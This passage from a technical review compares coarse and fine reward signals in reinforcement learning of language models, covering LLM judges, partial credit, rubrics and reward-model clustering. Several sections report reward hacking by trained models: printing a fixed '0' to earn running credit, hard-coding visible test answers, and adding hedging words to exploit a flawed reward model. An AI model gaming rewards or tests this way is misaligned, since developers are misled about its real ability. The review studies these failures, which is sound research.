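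The effective number of levels also depends on what the judge is grading. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini graded its own answers and gave 79% of them full marks on the 0–5 scale. Two random answers would therefore tie at least 62% of the time, so the scale had at most 1.6 effective levels. Judges also differ in how much of a scale they use. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that, on a 1–10 scale for solutions to research-level mathematics problems, GPT-OSS judges spread their scores widely while Qwen judges gave mostly scores near 10.

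Judges may also compress real differences in quality into a narrower range of scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human markers on Brazilian exam essays scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern is statistical, because the essays that people scored highest include some that they overrated. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) allowed for the noise in a human rater's scores and still found compression.

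### Repeating the same call

A judge can give different scores to the same answer on different calls because it samples its tokens at random. Researchers often measure this inconsistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between ratings with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each with identical prompts. When the judges said whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of these comparisons. The tasks differed as well as the scales, so these results don't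 show that three options are harder to use reliably than two.

Coarse verdicts can therefore be very noisy. Using the majority verdict from three runs improved accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 3 percentage points. Turning off the randomness made a judge repeatable but slightly less accurate than in an average random run.

Repeatability is also a poor target in itself. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge that always answers "yes" would be perfectly consistent. None of the 25 judges in that study was that extreme, and all of them used at least four points on a five-point scale.

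Averages over many answers are much steadier than single scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 answers per task ten times. The averages were precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their remaining uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

### Recovering finer scores from probabilities

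Wang and colleagues also found that the probability-weighted average of a judge's scores was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows how often each method picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 labelled pairs, with a tie counting as half.

| Judge | Most likely score, 9 levels | Average, 9 levels | Most likely score, 99 levels | Average, 99 levels |
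|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |

Both judges improved with averaging but not with 90 more levels. Most of the gain from averaging came from pairs that tied on the most likely score. With nine levels, the better response had the higher average in about 70% of those pairs. *JudgeMoE* (2026) likewise found that adding probability-weighted scores to written ones raised the average correlation with the reference ratings from 0.26 to 0.37.

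The method works less well if the judge writes out its reasoning first. By the time it reaches the score, one answer usually has most of the probability. With GPT-4o, reasoning cut the typical spread of the probabilities from 10% of the scale to 4%. With Llama, it lowered the accuracy of the average from 79.3% to 72.7%. The developer also needs access to the probabilities, and *Auditing the Judge* notes that one commercial service returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

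A developer without access can average several calls instead, but the benefit is uncertain. When Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten GPT-4 scores, the correlation with experts rose from 0.34 to 0.40 on the 1–5 scale but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 on the 1–10 scale. They also sampled the ten calls more randomly, which may have reduced the gain from averaging.

### How people compare

People also struggle to use very fine scales consistently. Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people to rate shops and restaurants on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points performed relatively poorly. Ratings became more reliable and better at distinguishing people's opinions up to about seven points, and tended to become less repeatable beyond ten.

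The judges that Gondara and colleagues tested also used the equivalent of seven to ten levels, but this may be a coincidence. Preston and Colman measured how reliable people's ratings were, while the effective number of levels measures only how widely a judge spreads its scores.

Whether judges are less consistent than people depends on the task. Stureborg and colleagues found that when rating summaries, GPT-4 agreed with itself less (an alpha of 0.59) than experts agreed with each other (0.66). But *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gave 54 judges a reference answer and a three-level scale, and 27 of them agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better.

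Judges seem to differ more in how harsh they are. On another set of essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* found that the average scores of two trained human markers differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15–33%.

### Agreement and usefulness for training

A judge that disagrees with people can still be useful for training. If it marks every output 20 points too low, its ICC with people falls, but the advantages in GRPO stay the same. A judge may also agree with people about which items are good across a varied benchmark, yet fail to rank similar outputs to the same prompt, which GRPO needs it to do.

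These studies also measure judges on fixed sets of answers, so they cannot show whether a policy would learn to exploit a judge's mistakes or whether better agreement would produce a better model. Zhang and colleagues examine the second question directly.

Gondara and colleagues trained models on data chosen by a judge, though without reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek pick the best responses using five grading formats, including accept/reject, 1–5 and 0–100, then trained copies of a small Qwen model to imitate the chosen responses. The chosen data differed greatly between formats. When they kept only the top 10% of prompts, the selections from two formats typically overlapped by only 2%.

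The resulting models were nevertheless hard to tell apart. Four other judges compared their answers with reference responses, and no format clearly beat another according to more than one of them. Accept/reject did worse than 1–5 in all 12 comparisons, but the experiment could not reliably detect win-rate differences smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points.

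## Training experiments with answers that a program can check

Checking answers with a program avoids much of the noise in a judge's scores, so experiments with verifiers compare coarse and fine rewards more cleanly. Most of them start with a pass/fail reward and test whether failed outputs should get partial credit.

### Partial credit that is easier to earn than success

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve competitive programming problems in Lua, a relatively uncommon language. The verifier ran each program on test inputs and checked its output. Under pass/fail, a program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In two other runs, a program that gave a wrong output but ran without an error earned 0.2.

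| Reward | Held-out problems from the training source | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| Pass/fail, two more runs with the same main settings | – | 19.9% and 21.6% |
| 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the pass/fail and partial-credit results overlap, and even the partial-credit runs did much better than the untrained model's 11%. The gap on the held-out problems is much larger, although it is based on 105 problems and a single pass/fail run.

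The programs show what went wrong. The models often announced a "draft" answer, then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". A program like this always runs, so it always earns 0.2. If a real attempt passes with probability p and crashes with probability c, its average reward is

p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c)

This is more than 0.2 only if p is greater than c/4. A model that solves 10% of problems therefore gets more reward by printing "0" if over 40% of its real attempts crash. Cutting the partial credit to 0.05 would lower the threshold to c/19, so real attempts would get more reward than printing "0" at a much lower solve rate. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the prompt, and the models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests.

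Shang and colleagues tested partial credit on instructions with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B with GRPO, using either partial credit (0.5 for each constraint met) or pass/fail (1 for meeting both, 0 otherwise). When a model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn both with pass/fail but only the easier one with partial credit. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well.

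Suppose a model meets the easier constraint 60% of the time and the harder one 5% of the time, independently. In a large group of outputs, the advantages are roughly as follows.

| Constraints met | Share of outputs | Advantage with 0.5 per constraint | Advantage with pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3% | +2.52 | +5.69 |
| Easier only | 57% | +0.65 | −0.18 |
| Harder only | 2% | +0.65 | −0.18 |
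| Neither | 38% | −1.21 | −0.18 |

With partial credit, outputs that meet only the easier constraint have a smaller advantage than those that meet both, but they are 19 times as common, so as a group they get about five times as much positive weight. If the model then nearly stops producing outputs that meet the harder constraint, almost every output earns 0.5 and GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from. These outputs resemble the mediocre output that delayed learning in Shang and colleagues' theory.

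The experiment also produced the opposite result. With some pairs of constraints, the model learned both quickly from partial credit even though one was much easier, and pass/fail sometimes failed completely because the model almost never met both at the start. The paper reports pairs chosen as representative examples, so it shows that each outcome can happen but not how often.

### Where partial credit made little difference

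In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to translate mathematics problems from English. They graded each translation by having the model attempt the translated problem six times. The binary reward was 1 if at least one answer was correct. The graded reward was 1 if accuracy stayed within 20 percentage points of accuracy on the English original, 0.5 if it fell further but was above zero, and 0 if every answer was wrong.

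The model averaged 47.4% on non-English mathematics problems after training with the binary reward and 46.8% after training with the graded one. Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They suggest that six attempts are too few to measure accuracy precisely enough to support the extra grade.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time in either language, so the translation has lost nothing. The researchers used only problems where at least two of six English attempts succeeded. On those problems, the graded reward would still mark down the translation about 22% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the binary reward. Dropping problems that the model could not reliably solve in English had a larger effect than the choice of reward. It cut the share of correct translations that received no reward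 from 31% to 5%, and raised accuracy in a simpler version of the method from 44.1% to 45.8%.

*Knowing When to Ask* also found nearly equal results from two rewards when training Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with search and calculation tools. One reward required an exact match with the reference answer. The other was token-level F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. For example, "Barack Obama" scores 0.8 against "Barack Hussein Obama".

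Accuracy, measured by exact match, averaged 48.2% across five sets of questions after training with F1 and 48.0% after training with exact match. F1 raised accuracy from 40.4% to 41.6% on HotpotQA and from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, two sets of multi-step factual questions. Both gains are larger than the reported variation between runs of 0.2 to 0.4 points. But F1 lowered accuracy on school mathematics and on questions about financial tables, where an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still have the wrong number.

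The training method may also have reduced the need for partial credit. After each use of a tool, a small component attached to the model estimated the chance of a correct final answer, and each step's advantage was the change in that estimate. A useful search could therefore earn credit even if the final answer was wrong, which is not possible in basic GRPO with an exact-match reward.

Several other projects used finer rewards successfully, but their main results do not isolate the effect of the reward. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO and a finer-grained reward on tasks such as counting characters. The model improved on several tasks, but it was also trained on new data made for those tasks.

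*SecureCodeRL*, a small pilot study from 2026, gave programs partial credit in stages for having valid syntax, running and producing some output. After this training, 60% of programs had valid syntax, compared with 45% after supervised training alone. The model passed at least one test on 5% of the problems, while the other versions passed none. This is encouraging for a model that starts near zero, but a program with valid syntax can still be far from correct.

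*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) used partial credit for completed steps. A small Qwen model wrote programs for 12 data science competitions, and many early programs crashed before producing a result. A separate language model added print statements that recorded progress, such as loading the data, so a program that crashed late received a higher reward than one that crashed immediately. The trained model beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. The method also corrected for differences in programs' running times, so partial credit may account for only part of the gain.

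### Starting pass rates and the path to success

The case for partial credit is strongest when a model almost never passes, because pass/fail rewards then tie in nearly every group of outputs. But Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that a pass rate of only 0.09% was enough for Qwen 3 4B to start learning a new programming language from pass/fail rewards. If every problem had that pass rate, about 3% of their groups of 32 outputs would contain a pass, or roughly 150 of the 5,369 groups in a training run. In Fortran and OCaml, rewards stayed at zero for the first several steps and then began to rise.

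Even those results depended partly on advice about common mistakes, which the researchers added to the prompts for these two languages. The advice raised the pass rate slightly without changing what the reward measured. Liu and colleagues also used a hint. When all the model's answers to a translated problem were wrong, they gave it the opening of a correct English solution and let it try again. This produced at least one correct answer for about 70–80% of such problems, and raised final accuracy from 44.1% to 46.5% in the simpler version of their method. When all of a model's answers get the same reward, hints like these can break the tie without rewarding a wrong answer.

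Partial credit also needs to reward something that leads to full success. A program has to load its data before it can train a model, so credit for loading data encourages a necessary step. A correct program also has to run, but the easiest way to earn credit for running is to write a program that prints "0", and improving that program does not lead to a solution. Getting most of a name right is usually closer to a correct answer than getting most of a number right.

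Small rewards for form are not always dangerous. Liu and colleagues gave 0.1 to wrong answers that followed the required format, stayed in the right language and did not repeat themselves. By the end of training, almost every answer met the language requirement, and only about 10% were repetitive even on hard competition problems. A real attempt was therefore unlikely to lose the 0.1. In Lua, by contrast, a real attempt could crash and lose the 0.2 that a fixed string would have earned.

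A separate reward for form may also be necessary when a correct answer doesn't guarantee the desired form. In the same study, models trained only on correctness switched almost entirely to reasoning in English. A bonus of 0.1 for using the language of the question kept the two Qwen3 models in that language 99.9% of the time, but it failed in Korean with a smaller model.

Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training started with partial credit and then switched to pass/fail. This did better than pass/fail throughout when the model almost never succeeded at first. The switch makes sense because partial credit is most useful before the first successes and does harm by continuing to reward outputs that do not fully succeed.

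### A third grade for "I don't know"

Pass/fail grading gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025 that this encourages models to guess, as it does students in a multiple-choice exam. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and tell the model how confident it should be before answering. If t is the required confidence, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% and 9 points when it is 90%. They proposed this mainly for benchmarks, but the arithmetic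 is the same for a training reward.

*TruthRL*, also from 2025, trained Qwen and Llama models with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards reduced hallucinations, or confidently stated false answers, by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning across four sets of factual questions.

The third grade changes what GRPO reinforces. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct, five are wrong and two are "I don't know".

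| Answer | Advantage with pass/fail | Advantage with three grades |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |

This is what a developer wants if the model lacks the fact and cannot work it out. It is riskier on a hard mathematics problem that the model could learn to solve. If seven attempts fail and one output says "I don't know", declining gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer gets under pass/fail. If the model declines every time, all its outputs get the same reward and it stops learning from the problem. So "I don't know" can become another mediocre output that is easier to produce than a solution.

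Another option is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper that introduced a method called RLCR. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.40 when it claims certainty, 0.45 when it claims 50% confidence, and 0.49 when it claims 70%. When its stated confidence matches its chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so the model also gains by becoming more accurate.

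In their experiments with a Qwen model on HotpotQA, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 with pass/fail training to 0.03 with a finer reward, while accuracy changed by only about a point. The verifier still gave only pass or fail, and the finer reward came from comparing that result with the confidence the model had stated.

This reward can also break ties among wrong answers, since one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01 and one given with 90% confidence loses 0.81. But it ranks these answers by overconfidence, not by how close they are to correct. In basic GRPO, the less confident answer's positive advantage also reinforces the faulty reasoning that came before it.

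### When the tests pass wrong code

Pass/fail rewards for code depend on tests that may let wrong programs through. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much this matters in a preregistered experiment, in which the main analysis was fixed before the data existed. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, trained on 250 short Python tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per task. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

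The weaker tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points but hardly affected what the model learned. On new tasks, which Zhang graded with the larger sets of tests, the model trained with stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher. The upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, well below the plan's largest acceptable loss of 1.5 points.

The weak tests rewarded many incorrect programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About 48% of these programs were wrong, with a margin of error from 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test or an invalid input. In similar experiments with two other small models, the share of wrong programs was 45% and 63%.

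These errors are systematic because the same wrong program passes every time. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones, so all the positive advantages in those groups went to these programs.

Even so, the policy did not learn to exploit the tests more over time. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs stayed roughly flat, and the untrained model was already making the same kinds of mistake. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, a single word earned a pass on every problem. A weakness in the tests for one Python task does not give the model a trick it can use on the next. Larger models or longer training might still find more general exploits.

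Developers can find most of these weaknesses before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted on which tasks wrong programs would be rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks where the count had revealed a problem, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

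### What developers do and recommend

In their reports on reasoning models, developers mostly favour strict checks of the final result. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes rewards for a correct answer and for following the required format. The company avoided reward models for these tasks because the policy might exploit them during large-scale training. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues kept pass/fail rewards after experimenting with partial credit.

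While developing its Magistral models in 2025, Mistral AI tested giving partial credit for code based on the share of tests passed. Fewer groups had tied scores, so the company discarded about a third as much training data and training went faster. But the final model scored about 2 percentage points lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained with pass/fail. Mistral suggested that partial credit can give a false signal about incorrect solutions. A program may pass most of the tests with an approach that works only for the simple cases.

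By contrast, OpenAI's guidance for customers who write their own graders recommends scores that rise smoothly as answers improve, rather than pass/fail verdicts, because gradual changes in score show the training algorithm which differences between answers matter. It also warns customers to close shortcuts that let a model earn high scores without real skill.

The two kinds of advice may suit different situations. A laboratory with many thousands of problems can discard those on which all outputs get the same score and still have plenty left. A customer with a few hundred examples and a low starting pass rate may need partial credit to get enough groups of outputs whose scores differ.

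## Training experiments with judges and reward models

When a task has no answer key, a finer scale gives the policy more differences to learn from, but some of those differences are mistakes by the judge or reward model. Results from training experiments differ on which effect is larger.

### True or false against marks out of ten

Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with 0–10 ratings for each rubric item. They used GRPO to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A much larger model then graded the trained policies on two sets of questions per subject. Each cell gives two scores out of 100, the first after training with true/false verdicts and the second after training with ratings.

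| Policy and judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weaker judge | 14.0 / 13.9 | 26.6 / 25.5 | 37.1 / 40.0 | 30.2 / 33.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker judge | 26.0 / 25.2 | 31.3 / 31.5 | 55.8 / 55.5 | 51.6 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, stronger judge | 15.8 / 16.4 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger judge | 26.1 / 26.9 | 32.1 / 32.6 | 55.7 / 58.9 | 52.2 / 52.0 |

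Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge. Only five comparisons have a gap larger than the standard deviation of either set of runs, and four of those favour ratings. The 16 results are also not independent, because each trained policy was evaluated on two tests.

Ratings helped even though they were not consistently more accurate than true/false verdicts. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority opinion of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings. Across both judges, ratings also agreed less often with the judge's own written critique in seven of eight settings. But they produced fewer tied pairs of outputs in all eight, and they changed less when the researchers repeated a call or told the judge to be stricter or more lenient. Apparently, a judge that is slightly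 less accurate on each criterion can still train a better policy if it separates more outputs.

The order in which the judge wrote its critique and verdict sometimes mattered more than the scale. In the standard set-up, the critique came first. With the weaker judge, putting the verdict first raised the average score by 1.8 points, compared with 0.4 for switching to ratings. With the stronger judge, changing the order made almost no difference, while ratings added 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it.

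### A coarser scale for a model that marks solutions

Garg and colleagues got the opposite result with CoRPO when they tried two rating scales for a policy that learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The policy could rate each solution only −2, −1, 1 or 2 on one scale, and any whole number from 0 to 10 on the other.

| Test | 0 to 10 | Four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, average accuracy over 16 attempts (mean@16) | 37% | 56% |
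| Same subject, at least one of 16 attempts correct (pass@16) | 85% | 83% |
| Other subject, average accuracy over 16 attempts | 50% | 53% |
| Other subject, at least one of 16 attempts correct | 82% | 82% |

The coarser scale made the policy more reliable on problems it already sometimes got right, but did not increase the number it could get right at all. An accuracy of 37% is below the 50% expected from guessing, since one of the two solutions is always correct. Equal ratings count as a failure, so the policy with the finer scale may often have rated both solutions the same.

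Garg and colleagues think the finer scale gave the policy many small partial credits that were too weak to learn from, but they did not test this separately. They report one result per scale and do not report how much results vary between runs. The figures for the four-rating scale also match those they give elsewhere for 200 steps of training on code, and average accuracy later reached 65.5%, so part of the gap may be a difference in learning speed.

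### Why the two results differ

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, only the judge used the scale, and the policy received a total. Garg and colleagues trained a policy to write the ratings itself, so changing the scale changed the task as well as the reward. The reward came from known correct answers, not from a judge. The result from Garg and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about how many levels a judge should use.

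The tasks also differ in whether an answer can be partly right. A solution to a coding problem is either correct or not, so the gap between a 7 and an 8 can reflect only a difference in the evaluator's confidence. A medical answer can partly meet a criterion, for example by naming a warning sign without telling the patient what to do about it. A rating can include partial credit for that, while a true/false verdict must count the criterion as either met or unmet.

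Scoring each criterion separately also makes a noisy scale safer to use, because averaging the scores reduces the error. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the judge's errors on them are independent, the error in the average is about a third of the error on one criterion. A single rating for the whole answer doesn't have this benefit. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared three rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B: pass/fail on the outcome, one rating for the whole answer, and a rubric of yes/no criteria. The rubric gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Under pass/fail, most outputs earned zero. The whole-answer rating was noisy, and training with it was unstable.

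Judge strength probably matters too, since ratings beat true/false verdicts in only three of eight comparisons with the weaker judge. Shan and Shao cite work suggesting that small evaluators may need more precise criteria than larger ones do. With a weak judge, splitting a criterion into several yes/no questions may work better than asking for a mark out of ten.

### Turning verdicts into one reward

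The developer has to combine the judge's verdicts into a reward, which can make the reward coarse again. *AdvancedIF* (2025) tested three rules for combining verdicts on prompts with several instructions. Rewarding an output only if it met every criterion led to a final score of 58.1. Rewarding the share of criteria met led to 53.6, and an equal mix of the two rules led to 55.7.

One proposed explanation is that the all-or-nothing rule makes the policy work on every criterion and matches how benchmarks of this kind score it. This fits the experiments by Shang and colleagues, in which partial credit sometimes let a policy satisfy only the easier of two constraints. The other proposed explanation, that mistakes on single criteria add noise to the share of criteria met, is less convincing because such mistakes affect the all-or-nothing rule too. If a judge is right about each of ten criteria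 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a perfect output only about 60% of the time.

Adding up verdicts also hides differences between outputs. If all ten criteria have the same weight, two outputs that each meet five of them get the same reward, even if they meet different ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward finer while keeping each verdict yes or no. It uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, and a criterion counts for more if it separates the current outputs well. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four sets of tasks.

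Writing more criteria also gives a finer total. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics of four sizes. The table averages the model's scores over three information-search tests and three expert-knowledge tests.

| Constraints in the rubric | Search tests | Expert knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
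| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

The longest rubrics did best on search, where a good report has to cover a lot of material, and the shortest did best on expert questions. But rubrics with 15–25 constraints did worse than the shortest on both kinds of test, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Grouping a reward model's scores

Reward clustering, the method that Viswanathan and colleagues use to give equally good outputs the same reward, turns the scores for each prompt into a few levels:

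1. The reward model scores each output four times with a few random units switched off, and the spread of the scores estimates how uncertain it is.
2. For each pair of outputs, the method treats the two scores as bell curves and calculates the probability that they differ by less than a set amount, Δ.
3. It merges the most similar outputs into groups, as long as that probability is above a set level for every pair in the group.
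4. It numbers the groups from lowest to highest, and each output's reward is the number of its group.

Suppose Δ is 10 points, the required probability is 80%, and each score has a standard deviation of 2.

| Output | Score | Reward after clustering | Advantage from the score | Advantage after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | +1.02 | +0.90 |
| B | 8 | 3 | +0.63 | +0.90 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
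| D | −15 | 1 | −1.60 | −1.51 |

Outputs A and B have a 98% chance of being within 10 points of each other, so they share a reward. B and C would also qualify, at 86%, but A and C have only a 36% chance, so C stays out of the group. Clustering also discards the size of the gaps between groups. C is 16 points above D and only 7 below B, but both gaps become one step in reward. This limits how far an output with an extreme score can stand out, which may account for some of the method's benefits.

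The developer has to choose Δ and the required probability for each reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues set them using 13 prompts they wrote themselves. The extra scoring slowed training from 64 to 56 prompts a minute.

The first test of the method used the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark. Prompts in this part can have several equally good answers. The table shows discriminative ability (separating good answers from bad) and specificity (treating equal answers as equal) before and after clustering.

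| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% → 97% | 42% → 53% |
| Skywork V2 | 98% → 96% | 45% → 50% |
| GRM | 97% → 83% | 41% → 79% |
| ArmoRM | 93% → 85% | 35% → 56% |

The average of the two measures rose for all four reward models. Averaging the four scores did not help, so the improvement came from the clustering. But the benchmark's own score fell for all four, with Skywork V1 dropping from 80 to 70. That score depends mainly on whether every good answer beats every bad one, and clustering sometimes puts a good and a bad answer in the same group.

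### Training on grouped scores

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether grouping prevents gaming by building reward models with a known flaw. In most of the training pairs, only the preferred response followed the instructions. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The resulting models mostly rewarded following instructions but also gave a little reward for hedging.

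Policies trained on the raw scores improved at first, then got worse at following instructions, especially with 20% hedging pairs. One policy answered a riddle correctly with "casino", but by step 112 it was adding "possibly" throughout its answer. With clustering, the policy hedged a little more than before training but kept following instructions. Clipping, which limits the most extreme scores, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

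This result fits the theory that levels help against a small, consistent bias, but the researchers designed the flaw to be small.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of instructions, mathematics and ordinary chat, using the four existing reward models without a verifier. Four reward models, three tests and two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model gave 24 comparisons, with three runs on each side. Clustering was significantly better in 10 and significantly worse in none. The standard for significance was loose, requiring roughly that the two averages differ by more than the runs' standard deviations. The table shows the results on MATH, where the untrained model scored 47.2%.

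| Reward model | Weak penalty: raw / clustered | Strong penalty: raw / clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% / 49.6% | 51.9% / 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% / 47.8% | 51.6% / 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% / 45.9% | 48.5% / 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% / 38.0% | 20.8% / 45.1% |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had made the policy much worse than the untrained model. Even with clustering, the policies trained with ArmoRM scored below the untrained model, so the method limited the damage but did not improve their mathematics. With the better Skywork models, clustering made little difference or did worse than raw scores. The fall from 51.6% to 33.4% is not significant because it came from one collapsed run, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. In that run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, a failure that also occurred with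 raw scores.

All these training results come from one base model and one algorithm, GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that grouping scores could slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

### Learning the levels from people

Clustering requires deciding how large a difference in score matters. The people who compare outputs for a reward model's training data often provide this information by marking one output as "slightly better" or "significantly better", but the usual training method uses only which output they preferred. Some developers have added the degree of preference to training by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a gap between scores of 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

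Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn these cut-offs from the data. If s is the first output's score minus the second's, and ζ is the cut-off at the top of a preference level, the probability that a person chooses that level or a lower one is

1 / (1 + e^(s − ζ))

Suppose the cut-off between "about equal" and "slightly better" is 0.5, and the cut-off between "slightly better" and "significantly better" is 2. If the first output scores 1 point higher than the second, the model predicts a 38% chance of "about equal" or worse, 35% of "slightly better" and 27% of "significantly better". Training adjusts the scores and the cut-offs together to fit people's answers.

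The resulting reward models matched or beat those with hand-set values on several benchmarks, and about 85% of their predictions were within one level of the person's answer. The reward is still a continuous score, but a developer could use the band that people call "about equal" to decide which differences to ignore, instead of a Δ chosen from 13 prompts. These results measure how well a reward model predicts preferences, and Razin and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy.

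### Rewards that level off

A developer can also keep every difference in score but make differences near the top count for less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose that a reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. They use the formula

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(reference score − score))

The reference score is the reward model's score for an answer to the same prompt from the policy before this training. An output that matches the reference score gets a reward of 0.50, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98. Going from 4 to 8 points above the reference adds less than 0.02, so the policy gains little from reaching very high scores, where the reward model is least reliable. The reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person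 would prefer the output to the reference.

This curve is a compromise between fine and coarse rewards because it keeps the outputs in the same order, but a steeper one would approach pass/fail with the cut-off at the reference score. Fu and colleagues also tried a curve three times as steep and shifted 3 points to the right. An output 1 point better than the reference then earned only 0.002, much like an output that falls short of a demanding pass mark. The policy learned more slowly at first and still gamed the reward model later.

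The main experiment compared eight ways of limiting reward hacking when training Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization. After each policy had trained for one pass through the training data, DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers with those of the model before this training. The table gives win rates for some of these methods, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
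| Score limited to one standard deviation either side of the running average | 0.0% |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
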